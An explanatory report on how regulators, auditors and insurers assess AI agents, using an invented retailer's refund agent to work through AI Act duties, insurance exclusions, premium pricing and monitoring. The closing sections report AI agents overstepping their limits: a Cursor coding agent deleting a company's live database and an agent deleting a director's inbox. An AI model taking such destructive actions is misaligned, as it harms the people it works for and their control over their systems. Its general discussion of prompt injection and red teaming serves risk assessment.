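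American bank regulators have moved towards fewer requirements. From 2011, banks followed joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which became a reference for other industries. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. Under the new guidance, banks should still validate a model's conceptual soundness, which requires some understanding of how it works, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes, which tests its reliability.

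But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it wouldn't cover a bank's own version of the refund agent. It also sets no enforceable standards, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, adds that ignoring it won't lead to supervisory criticism. SR 11-7, the guidance it replaced, has been withdrawn, so citing it as the US rule for banks' AI is out of date. Other laws still apply, including the requirement that lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit. The bank regulators plan to ask for public comments on AI, so the gap may be temporary.

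Insurance supervisors have issued guidance on the AI that insurers use, for instance to set prices or handle claims. The guidance doesn't address whether an insurer should cover another company's AI. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), applies existing principles and adds no new requirements. It warns that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, unlawful patterns may go undetected. Insurers also remain responsible for systems they buy. The IAIS notes that many insurers buy from the same few suppliers, so one failure could affect them all.

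The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on insurers' use of AI systems that are not high-risk under the AI Act. It calls for measures proportionate to the risk and lets insurers compensate for a system's limited explainability with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that calls for insurers to have a written programme for managing AI and lists the documents an examiner may request. About half the states had adopted it by 2025. Under all this guidance, insurers present their evidence to their supervisors, usually on request and not before launch.

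### Audits of the companies that build the models

Some laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act requires these developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks and to try to make the models misbehave. A voluntary EU code of practice from 2025 asks for independent outside evaluators in most cases. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit duty for frontier developers.

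On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court, so an outsider who wants to rely on it has to check what the auditors examined and whether they published their findings.

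An audit of this kind could help the retailer a little, for example by showing whether its supplier tests new versions before release. But these rules mainly target severe dangers from the models themselves, such as help with weapons. An auditor could confirm that a developer kept every promise in its safety framework without learning how often a refund agent built on the developer's model pays the wrong amount.

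### When the documents are better than the system

A company can have complete documents for a poor product. Breast implants made by the French manufacturer PIP carried the CE mark, and the notified body TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never inspected the implants or the business records. In 2010, French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. The EU Court of Justice later ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits or examine the products, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory for many medical devices.

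The AI Act is open to the same objection. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* finds 16 requirements in Article 13 and links only two to risks specific to AI. The others concern processes and documents. EN 18286 doesn't fix this, because a company could have an exemplary quality management system and still release an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong. Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so they don't face even announced visits before launch.

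Still, an outsider can't check a claim that nobody has written down. A useful file lets an outsider find out that the system is poor. An auditor who doubts the refund agent's 2% error rate could run it on 200 fresh cases. About four will fail if the claim is right, and about 20 if the true rate is 10%. The auditor can do this only if the file identifies the exact configuration tested, as Pan and colleagues require. Regulators could do much to answer the objection by rerunning a sample of tests instead of checking that a test report exists.

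### The refund agent's file

The retailer built the agent on a rented model and will run it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. If it serves customers in the EU, it should first check the agent's purpose against Annex III. Deciding refunds isn't on the list, so the agent is not high-risk and the requirements in Articles 13 to 15 don't apply. The small model that scores claims for fraud doesn't change this, because profiling matters only for systems with a listed purpose. But if the retailer later let the agent offer payment plans based on customers' ability to pay, the agent would be assessing their credit, which is on the list.

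Some duties apply anyway. Since 2 August 2026, the agent has had to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The retailer must also take steps to help its staff understand AI, and it must comply with the GDPR and consumer law.

The agent's test results could be misleading if the retailer's written policy conflicts with consumer law. In the EU, a seller is generally liable for faults that were present at delivery and appear within two years. The customer with the cracked vase would therefore still have rights after the retailer's 30 days, usually starting with repair or replacement. An agent that applied the 30-day limit to every damaged item could score 98% against the policy and still break the law each time it turned such a customer away. A lawyer has to check the policy before the engineers use it to mark the 3,000 cases.

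The agent isn't high-risk, but the retailer would be wise to prepare a short file along the same lines, because a regulator, court or insurer may ask for most of it.

| Document | Contents (figures invented) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The agent's purpose, the reasons it falls outside Annex III, and changes that would reopen the question | Verifying claims |
| Specification | Definitions of failure; limits of 3% wrong refunds and one disclosure in 100,000 requests, dated before the test | Preventing harm |
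| Legal review | A lawyer's approval of the refund policy for each country | Preventing harm |
| Reliability tests | 60 wrong refunds in 3,000 cases, with an interval of 1.6% to 2.6%, and the exact version tested | Verifying claims |
| Robustness tests | Failure rates for rephrased messages, broken tools and sale periods; attacks tried, by whom and for how long | Preventing harm |
| Reasons and appeals | The AI notice, sample refusals with reasons, replay tests of those reasons, and staff who can reverse a decision | Contesting decisions |
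| Data protection | Assessment of privacy risks, the restriction on the lookup tool, and attempts to bypass it | Preventing harm |
| Supplier's information | Documentation on the model, and a contract that requires notice of changes | Verifying claims |

The supplier's documentation should be available, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them. For a high-risk system, the Act also requires a written agreement on technical access and other help, which the retailer has to negotiate itself.

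The file should present the limit of two disclosures a year as the retailer's own, because the GDPR has no such allowance. Even one disclosure may lead to a complaint or a claim for compensation. A run of 3,000 tests without a disclosure can't show that the agent meets even the retailer's limit, so the most important evidence in the file is the record of attempts to bypass the restriction on the lookup tool.

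## How insurers decide whether to cover a system

The retailer's file for regulators also contains most of what an insurer will want to see. (The retailer, its refund agent and all figures about them are invented.) Before applying for new cover, the retailer should check what its existing policies cover, because some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies.

### Policies that don't mention AI

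Many business policies neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI. Insurers call any resulting cover "silent". Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. This suits neither side, because the insurer has charged nothing for the risk and the policyholder learns only after a loss whether the insurer will pay.

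The retailer could easily end up in such a dispute:

| Loss | Policy that might pay | What the insurer could argue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends one customer's order details to another | Cyber | Nobody gained unauthorised access, because the agent was allowed to read the database |
| A customer talks the agent into paying a false claim | Crime | The policy covers deceiving an employee, not software |
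| A customer loses a valid refund through wrong advice | Errors and omissions, which covers professional mistakes | An automated reply isn't a professional service |

An article in the National Law Review warns that insurers may use an argument like the last one.

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware of 2017, companies claimed for losses under policies written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then required policies to state whether they covered such losses. The law firm Fenwick sees AI following a similar path, with exclusions so far more common than explicit cover.

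The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording. (It has no connection with ISO, the standards body.) Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add any of these forms to a general liability policy:

| Form | What it excludes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
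| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Trout and colleagues point out that this definition puts a chatbot that only answers questions in the same class as an agent that moves money.

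These exclusions would remove little of the retailer's coverage. A wrong refund causes a purely financial loss, which general liability insurance doesn't normally cover anyway. Coverage for a disclosure of order details is less clear, because "personal and advertising injury" usually includes some invasions of privacy. The exclusions could defeat a claim on that basis, although many policies already exclude data breaches.

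The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader, "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of pension funds. According to Trout and colleagues, US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers have filed. Courts have not yet decided how broadly the exclusions apply.

### What insurers say they cover

A firm that wants certainty needs affirmative cover, whose wording expressly includes losses caused by AI. Leung and colleagues mapped this market in mid-2026. They listed 55 threats, such as hallucination and prompt injection, and 26 insurance products, and classified what each product's insurer had said publicly about each threat. In 969 of the 1,430 combinations they found no position. The other 461 divided as follows:

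| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

Leung and colleagues based their map on public statements, not paid claims, so it doesn't show that insurers cover half of all AI risk. If a product page named hallucination, they counted hallucination as covered, whatever the contract said, and they call their count of affirmative positions an upper bound. The percentages also depend on which products they chose. Of the 26, fourteen were sold specifically to cover AI, six were traditional policies and six were exclusions.

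The liability policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had affirmative positions on 44 threats, and one from a rival, Armilla, had 30. These counts also need careful interpretation, because broad phrases such as "AI agent failure" capture many threats at once. A guarantee that pays when accuracy falls below a stated figure captures fewer threats, but leaves less room for dispute about when it applies.

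Insurers also do not offer the most cover where the most incidents occur. A companion paper compared the threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents. Seven products covered model drift, for which the paper found no incidents, and only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. Reporting could explain part of this mismatch, since a company whose model slowly loses accuracy rarely makes the news. Claims records would be better evidence, but none of the insurers selling affirmative cover has published them in enough detail.

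### The questionnaire

Trout and colleagues propose how an insurer should assess an application. They draw on people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, but the lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC and so has an interest in detailed testing and a larger market for AI insurance.

An underwriter would start with what the system does and how much it can do alone. The retailer's answers might look like this:

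| Question | Answer (invented) | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does it deal with customers? | Yes, 200,000 requests a year | Higher |
| Does it recommend or act? | It pays refunds itself and sends 10% of requests to staff | Higher |
| What is the most it can do in one step? | Pay $500 | Lower |
| How open-ended is its task? | Three tools and one written policy | Lower |
| Does it work with other agents? | No | Lower |
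| Who is responsible for it? | A named manager who can switch it off | Lower |

Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful answers concern the responsible manager's knowledge, powers and record. An underwriter could ask the manager about the "rule of two", which says that an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, which are close to the lethal trifecta. A manager who knew this and could show how the restricted lookup tool limits the damage would be more reassuring than one who said the agent was "secure".

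The underwriter then examines the retailer's controls by asking how it approves changes, whether it can return to an earlier version of the agent, which filters and access limits it uses, what it records, and how staff take over a case. The underwriter needs figures on staff oversight as well as a description of it. If staff reviewed 20,000 requests and changed the agent's proposed decision on only five, the agent might be excellent, or staff might be approving its decisions without reading the requests.

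Questionnaires are a weak basis for cover on their own. Applicants misunderstand questions or give flattering answers, and an annual form goes out of date when the system changes. Underwriters may also be too easily satisfied. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These results suggest that underwriters are overconfident, but they can't show by how much because the two groups answered different questions.

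### Four kinds of test

To check the answers, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use four kinds of test:

| Test | What it involves | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Standard tasks that many systems attempt | A rough comparison and an early warning |
| Performance evaluation | Realistic tasks for this system | An estimate of how often it fails |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attacks | An idea of how bad a failure could be |
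| Chaos testing | Deliberate faults in tools or other agents | Whether a fault spreads or stays contained |

The 3,000 refund cases make up a performance evaluation. Insurers usually estimate the frequency of losses from past claims, but claims records on AI agents are scarce and quickly go out of date. A performance evaluation measures the system the insurer would cover, including its documents, tools and limits. This matters because two companies could build refund agents on the same model and have very different error rates.

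Red teaming is less conclusive than Trout and colleagues suggest. They say it puts an upper bound on losses, and that a system that leaks no sensitive data under sustained attack has a smaller worst case. But a successful attack shows only that losses can be at least that bad, and a failed one may mean that the attackers were weak, as in the original tests of many published defences. The payment tool's $500 cap does limit each refund, but the insurer still has to consider how many refunds an attacker could obtain.

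### Which properties the insurers ask about

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, issued its first AI policy in 2018, for a fraud detection model. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its aiSure cover as "model-agnostic", meaning any type of model can qualify. The premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. The insurer first examines how the customer built the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data and weak monitoring, and then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. The FAQ links to a whitepaper and two research papers, one on assessing risk in models that sort cases into classes and one on models that predict numbers.

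Munich Re does not state interpretability as a condition for cover. One of its examples is a company that uses "black-box AI" to screen job applicants and wants cover against discrimination claims. Frank Schmid of Gen Re takes a similar position and would judge a model by its predictive benefit.

Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, offers up to €15 million of cover in partnership with Munich Re. An AI company guarantees its customer a level of accuracy, and Mosaic covers what the company owes if the model falls short. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives the example of a fraud detector guaranteed to catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic requires records comparing the model's past predictions with actual outcomes, to check that the guarantee is realistic. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, its underwriters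 look at what the model does and how people use its outputs. The product leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies.

Armilla and AIUC are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Armilla began selling AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Its policy covers errors by AI models and failures by AI agents. Leung and colleagues report that Armilla consults published lists of security threats when it prices a separate product warranty, so robustness to attack affects the warranty's price.

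AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover, tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make an agent fail, invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and the premium reflects how safe the system is. To be certified, an agent has to reach set scores in tests that auditors repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter.

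Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, with three alternatives. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against hallucination, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and an outside test. NIST's framework recommends safeguards but doesn't require them. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general control on invalid outputs. ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, doesn't mention hallucination. AIUC-1 therefore gives an insurer more information about how a particular agent performs, but it is more rigid, takes more work to follow, and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model. AIUC staff contributed to the comparison, as the report discloses, and AIUC-1 is too new for claims to show whether certified agents cause smaller losses.

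Cowbell's policy is for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes the policy as if it were already on sale, but the National Law Review gives a start date of 1 January 2027. The policy pays after an "AI Incident", which can mean that an agent exceeded its authority, acted without approval, exposed data or produced inaccurate output. Manipulation and drift can also count. Besides the usual information, Cowbell assesses observability (how the business monitors its AI), autonomy and governance.

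| Insurer | Main evidence it mentions | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Development process, past performance and its stability | Reliability, and robustness to drift |
| Mosaic | Past predictions compared with outcomes | Reliability |
| Armilla | Threat lists, for its warranty | Robustness to attack |
| AIUC | Audit and quarterly tests | Reliability and robustness |
| Cowbell | Observability, autonomy and governance | None directly |

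None of the five insurers publicly requires interpretability, although they may ask for more in their application forms. Cowbell comes closest with observability, but a business can monitor everything an agent does without knowing why.

The retailer's choice of policy affects which losses are covered. Mosaic's product doesn't fit, because the retailer built the agent for itself and hasn't guaranteed its accuracy to anyone. Munich Re offers a version that covers a company's own losses even if nobody sues. Cowbell's policy would count a disclosure as an incident. Bacudo says its cover for direct transaction losses applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and failed controls, so losses from an agent that misread the refund policy while acting within its authority might not qualify.

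### The price of a guarantee

Trout and colleagues suggest a formula for the premium:

$$\text{premium}=\frac{\text{severity}\times\text{probability}\times\text{exposure}\times\text{system}\times\text{sector}\times\text{accumulation}}{1-\text{margin}}$$

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next two adjust it for the system's features and the industry. The accumulation term adds a charge for the chance that many policyholders claim at once. The margin is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps for costs and profit, here a quarter.

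Suppose an insurer covered every wrong refund and made no adjustments. The expected loss would be 60 × 0.02 × 200,000, or $240,000, and the premium would be $320,000. On average, the retailer would pay $80,000 more than it got back. Since it can predict these losses quite well, it should treat them as a running cost rather than insure them.

A performance guarantee covers only the unexpected part. The insurer promises that no more than 3% of the year's requests will end in a wrong refund, and pays $60 for each one above that. The retailer bears the first 6,000 wrong refunds, worth $360,000, itself. In a year with a 3.5% error rate, it would make 7,000, and the insurer would pay for 1,000 of them, or $60,000. If the chance of such a year is 20%, and the insurer pays nothing in other years, then

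$$\text{expected payout}=0.20\times 60{,}000=12{,}000,\qquad \text{premium}=\frac{12{,}000}{1-0.25}=16{,}000$$

The 20% chance of a bad year matters more than anything else in this calculation, and the insurer can't get it from the 3,000 tests. The upper end of their interval is 2.6%, so the agent would be unlikely to exceed 3% if nothing changed. Most of the premium covers the chance that conditions will change, so it depends mainly on robustness, although the guarantee's trigger is a measure of reliability. In the earlier example, a sale raised the error rate to 5%. If half of the year's requests came in during sales, the average would be 3.5%, so an underwriter needs to know the retailer's sales plans and its results on discounted orders. If the chance of a bad year were 10%, the premium would be $8,000, and at 40% it would be $32,000.

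Good controls can lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% after safety inspections. An insurer that priced AI systems the same way would charge less for a design such as CaMeL than for a filter. A 25% discount would cut the retailer's premium from $16,000 to $12,000.

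The contract also has to specify how to count errors. Staff can't recheck 200,000 decisions, so suppose they audit a random 3,000. If the true error rate were exactly 3%, the insurer should pay nothing. But the measured rate would exceed 3% about half the time, and paying out on these chance results would cost the insurer about $15,000 a year on average, more than the expected payout above. A larger audit would reduce this cost, as would a rule that the insurer pays only when the measured rate is clearly above 3%.

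The payout also depends on the period over which the error rate is measured. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10% for one week, the retailer would make about 300 extra wrong refunds, costing about $18,000. The annual error rate would still be only about 2.2%, so an annual guarantee would pay nothing.

### Why disclosures are harder to price

The same 3,000 tests found no disclosures, which gives the insurer very little evidence for setting a premium. As calculated earlier, that result is consistent with 200 disclosures a year, which would cost $1 million and, with the same margin, lead to a premium of about $1.3 million. It is also consistent with the retailer's own limit of two a year, at which the expected loss is $10,000 and the premium about $13,000.

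A sublimit of $100,000 a year for disclosures would cut the insurer's uncertainty about its expected payout from a factor of 100 to a factor of ten. The expected payout would be about $10,000 at the low rate and $100,000 at the high one. But the retailer would bear most of the losses in a very bad year.

The insurer would do better to remove the uncertainty. It could make the restricted lookup tool a condition of cover and have its own testers try to bypass it. If the restriction holds, the insurer no longer has to estimate how often the language model would disclose other customers' orders. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta. They suggest that underwriters consider it when deciding whom to cover and on what conditions.

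### When many policyholders claim at once

An insurer that sold the $16,000 guarantee to 1,000 similar retailers would collect $16 million. If each retailer had an independent 20% chance of a bad year, about 200 would claim, and in 95% of years claims would total between $10.5 million and $13.5 million, which the premiums would easily cover.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model and have their bad years at the same time. The expected payout is still $12 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in four years out of five and $60 million in the fifth. It needs $44 million beyond that year's premiums to stay solvent. If holding this money in reserve cost 10% a year, each retailer would have to pay another $4,400. This is accumulation risk, and it raises the price even though the expected loss per agent is unchanged.

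Real cases will fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, and withdrew it about a week later. A refund agent with the same fault might accept more false claims, and so might competitors' agents built on the same model. Many deployers could also suffer losses at once from an outage at one of the three big cloud companies, a flaw in a widely used application, or a court ruling that makes every deployer liable for something new.

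Some features of the market reduce the danger. Model companies offer several kinds of model, which may fail in different ways, and many developers keep a second supplier ready. The retailer could also keep a second supplier, but it would have to run its 3,000 cases on the backup model too.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the supplier's model. This leaves the retailer without cover for faults in the most important part of its agent. The retailer could ask its supplier to accept some of the liability, although Leung and colleagues note that suppliers' promises to pay are narrow. They also found no product that covers losses accumulating across many policyholders. They consider several remedies, including a pool shared by reinsurers, a government guarantee and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. The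 bonds would need a trigger that everyone can observe, and there is no agreed trigger for AI. An outage is easy to observe, but it may cost policyholders much less than a subtle error that lasts for months.

### Why opacity still matters

An insurer can price an opaque system from its record, but applying an exclusion requires knowing what caused the loss. Suppose the retailer's insurance policy excludes failures of the supplier's model. If the replay test described earlier shows that the old refund policy caused the refusal on the cracked vase, the fault lies in the retailer's documents and the insurance covers the loss. If it doesn't, engineers can send the customer's message to the model without any of the retailer's documents or instructions. If the model still interprets "cracked" as "unwanted", the fault is probably in the supplier's model and the exclusion applies.

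Nobody would investigate a single $60 refund this way, but the $60,000 payout under the guarantee could depend on the same question. Investigators might replay 200 of the year's wrong refunds, chosen at random, and trace 80 to the supplier's model. The insurer could then argue that the exclusion applies to 40% of the payout, or $24,000. In US courts the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it also has reason to avoid covering systems that nobody can investigate.

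The cause can also determine how many claims there are. As the example of the airline's retention showed, an insurer may pay for many small losses if they count as one event and pay nothing if they count separately. After the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, insurers and policyholders disputed whether the attacks were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify in advance what connects losses, such as by counting all errors from one faulty dataset as one event, though someone still has to show that the errors came from that dataset.

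Li, an actuarial consultant, describes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li writes that "the audit trail is thin, and the behavior is nondeterministic", and considers this the central difficulty in pricing insurance for such agents.

Opacity might also justify a higher premium before anything goes wrong. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model the total loss as

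$$x = D\,(l_{\text{AI}} + l_\theta)$$

where $D$ is the number of users, $l_{\text{AI}}$ is the loss from errors that the company can reduce by working harder, and $l_\theta$ is an extra loss from the unpredictability of a black box. If an insurer added ten cents a request for this, the retailer's expected loss would rise by $20,000 a year. But the model doesn't show that opacity causes such losses. Ge and Zhu assumed the extra term, and their example uses logistic regression, one of the easier kinds of model to read. They also expect the term to shrink as people learn more about AI.

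For most claims, insurers don't need to understand how the network works internally. Trout and colleagues consider analysing its internals impractical for now, because researchers disagree about how far to trust the tools and suppliers are reluctant to give access. Replaying a decision doesn't require this analysis, but it does require the version of the model that made the decision. The retailer rents its model, and the supplier may retire that version before a claim arrives. If the insurer makes replay a condition of cover, the retailer needs a contract that keeps the old version available for as long as claims are possible.

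## Keeping approval and cover valid after deployment

When a supplier retires a model version, the retailer can no longer replay old decisions or use the refund agent's 2% error rate as evidence. (The retailer, its agent and all figures about them are invented.) A change to the model, instructions, policy or tools invalidates any test results that depend on what changed. Evidence can also expire without any change by the retailer, because customers start making different requests or the supplier updates its model.

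### Which changes call for which tests

The retailer can decide in advance what each kind of change puts in doubt, and rerun only the relevant tests. Rerunning every test after every change would be slow, and staff would soon start making small changes without telling anyone.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All of it | The 3,000 cases, repeated runs, rephrased messages, adaptive attacks, and the confidence level at which cases go to staff |
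| New instructions | Decisions and conduct | The 3,000 cases and the attacks |
| New refund policy | The right answers | Legal review, a corrected answer key and the affected cases |
| New version of a tool | Disclosures and double payments | Attempts to bypass the lookup restriction, timeouts and changed data formats |
| New use, such as a second language or refunds above $500 | The operating envelope | Cases drawn from the new use, and the check of its legal classification |

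Whoever proposes a change writes down which rows apply, and a colleague checks the list. The new version has to meet the old thresholds. It then handles 5% of requests for a week, about 190 in total, while the previous version handles the rest. A trial this small will reveal gross faults but not a modest rise in errors. Pan and colleagues treat each change as a repair and compare failure rates before and after it.

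Model updates are the hardest change to manage because the supplier controls the timing. Many suppliers offer both dated versions, which stay the same until they are retired, and a general name that always points to the newest version. The retailer should use a dated version, and its contract should require the supplier to give notice of retirement. Running 100 known cases through the model every night may also reveal a change that the supplier didn't announce.

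Before switching to a new version, engineers should run both versions on the same 3,000 cases. Suppose the old version gets 60 wrong and the new one 78. Both fail on the same 48 cases, the old one alone fails on 12, and the new one alone fails on 30. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Had they been tested on different cases, chance could easily explain the gap between 60 and 78. The 95% interval for the new version's error rate runs from 2.1% to 3.2%, so the retailer can no longer say that the rate is below its 3% limit.

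### Counting failures in live use

For each request, the log should record the configuration, what the agent retrieved, every tool call and permission check, any action by staff, and the outcome. Trout and colleagues suggest that suppliers could add signals such as how often their own filters block a customer's requests. A summary of outputs by topic could also show that the agent has moved from customer support into financial advice, a change of use that perhaps nobody has approved.

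A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the number of opportunities to fail. Suppose complaints fall from 100 in December to 80 in February, while requests fall from 25,000 to 12,000. The complaint rate has risen from 0.4% to 0.67%. The right measure of exposure depends on the type of failure. For double payments it is the number of calls to the payment tool, and for disclosures it is the number of order lookups.

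Complaints are also a poor substitute for checking the agent's decisions against correct answers. A customer who is wrongly denied a refund may complain weeks later, and one who wrongly receives a refund will probably never complain. If the agent's error rate rises to 3.5% because it accepts more false claims, the complaint rate may not change. If half of all complaints take more than a month to arrive, the latest month will look better than it was. The retailer should group complaints by the date of the agent's decision and compare each month's complaints after the same waiting period.

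The retailer needs a random sample of all requests, because the cases that staff already handle are the ones the agent was least confident about. The sample needs to include the agent's proposed decisions on the requests it hands over. The auditors may also need outside evidence, such as courier records, because a customer's message can't show whether a parcel reported missing actually arrived.

### An alarm for the refund agent

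A control chart plots the same measurement at regular intervals, with limits that show how far chance alone is likely to move it. Suppose staff audit 1,000 random decisions a month. At a 2% error rate they expect 20 errors, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times 0.02\times 0.98}\approx 4.4$$

The traditional upper limit is three standard deviations above the expected count, or 33.3, so the alarm would go off at 34 errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of reaching an alarm level $c$ in one month is

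$$P(X\ge c)=\sum_{k=c}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}p^k(1-p)^{1000-k}$$

Setting $p$ to 0.02 gives the false-alarm rate, and setting it to 0.035 gives the chance of detecting a rise to 3.5%.

| Alarm level | False alarms | Rise to 3.5% detected in the first month | Detected within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 errors | 0.24% of months, or one in 34 years | 59% | 83% |
| 30 errors | 2.1% of months, or one in 4 years | 83% | 97% |

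Pan and colleagues say the choice of monitoring method should reflect the costs of false alarms and late detection. A rise to 3.5% means 250 extra wrong refunds a month, costing $15,000. The lower alarm level detects the rise about half a month sooner on average, saving about $7,000. If investigating a false alarm costs $5,000, the lower level adds about $1,100 a year in investigation costs. It is therefore the better choice if such a rise happens more than about once every six or seven years. The retailer sets the alarm at 30.

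Reaching 30 errors in a month is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent has exceeded its 3% limit, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.1% to 4.3%. A smaller rise, to 2.5%, would set off the alarm in fewer than one month in five, so the retailer should also track the total over several months. Six months at that rate would produce about 150 errors, 2.8 standard deviations above the expected 120.

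The false-alarm rate is accurate only if errors are independent and the auditors are right. If errors cluster as much as Waymo's disengagements did, false alarms will occur in about 6% of months. If auditors wrongly fail 1% of correct decisions, they will report about 30 errors in an average month even though the agent hasn't changed. A second person should therefore check every reported error before it counts.

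At $4 a case, the audits cost $48,000 a year. Suppose a rise to 3.5% would cost $180,000 if it went unnoticed for a year, and detecting it early would save about $162,000 of that. If the chance of such a rise is 20% a year, the expected saving is only about $32,000, so the retailer would need another reason to audit this many cases, such as a condition in its insurance policy. The audits could also help with the performance guarantee. In the earlier example, the insurer would pay out about $15,000 a year because of chance if the error rate were measured from 3,000 decisions, and half that if it were measured from 12,000.

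The audits are unlikely to catch disclosures. If these occur at the retailer's limit of one in 100,000, a month's audit has about a 1% chance of including one. Software therefore has to compare the account in every reply with the customer's login.

### From an incident to a claim

Suppose this check finds that the agent has sent a customer someone else's order details. A tool update three weeks earlier had removed the restriction on lookups, and nobody had rerun the tests that try to bypass it afterwards.

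The responsible manager stops all automated replies that contain order details and passes those requests to staff. Before restoring the old tool, engineers copy the logs, the settings and the current version of everything the agent uses, because restoring it could overwrite the evidence. They then search every reply since the update and find three more disclosures. The four disclosures cost about $20,000 and are already twice the annual limit. Trout and colleagues note that the lawyers and publicists whom cyber insurers send after a breach can't do this technical work, and recommend that insurers arrange for specialists in advance.

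Under the GDPR, the retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice covers the kind of data, the number of people affected, the likely consequences and the retailer's response, and the retailer can add details later. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only where the risk is high.

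The retailer should contact its insurer the same day, because late notice can endanger a claim and many policies require the insurer's consent before the policyholder hires lawyers or admits fault. The claims adjuster will compare what the retailer did with what it said it would do. If its insurance application described the lookup restriction as a permanent control, the record of the tool update could matter more to the claim than anything the agent did.

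Trout and colleagues want incident reports to cover the system, the circumstances, the agent's errors and the organisation's decisions, such as ignoring a warning, but they acknowledge that companies may hide such findings for fear of creating evidence of negligence. After the repair, the retailer should check that it worked. If about 30,000 requests, nearly two months' worth, pass without a disclosure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the disclosure rate is below one in 10,000. That bound is still ten times the limit, so the retailer also has to repeat the attempts to bypass the restriction.

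### PocketOS: a loss without an intruder

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking management software to car rental firms. The deletion took about nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data.

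Because the data was recovered, an insurer would expect to pay for more than 30 hours of disruption and for reconstructing bookings, but not for three months of lost data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* before the recovery, when his newest usable backup was three months old. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) still described the backups as lost.

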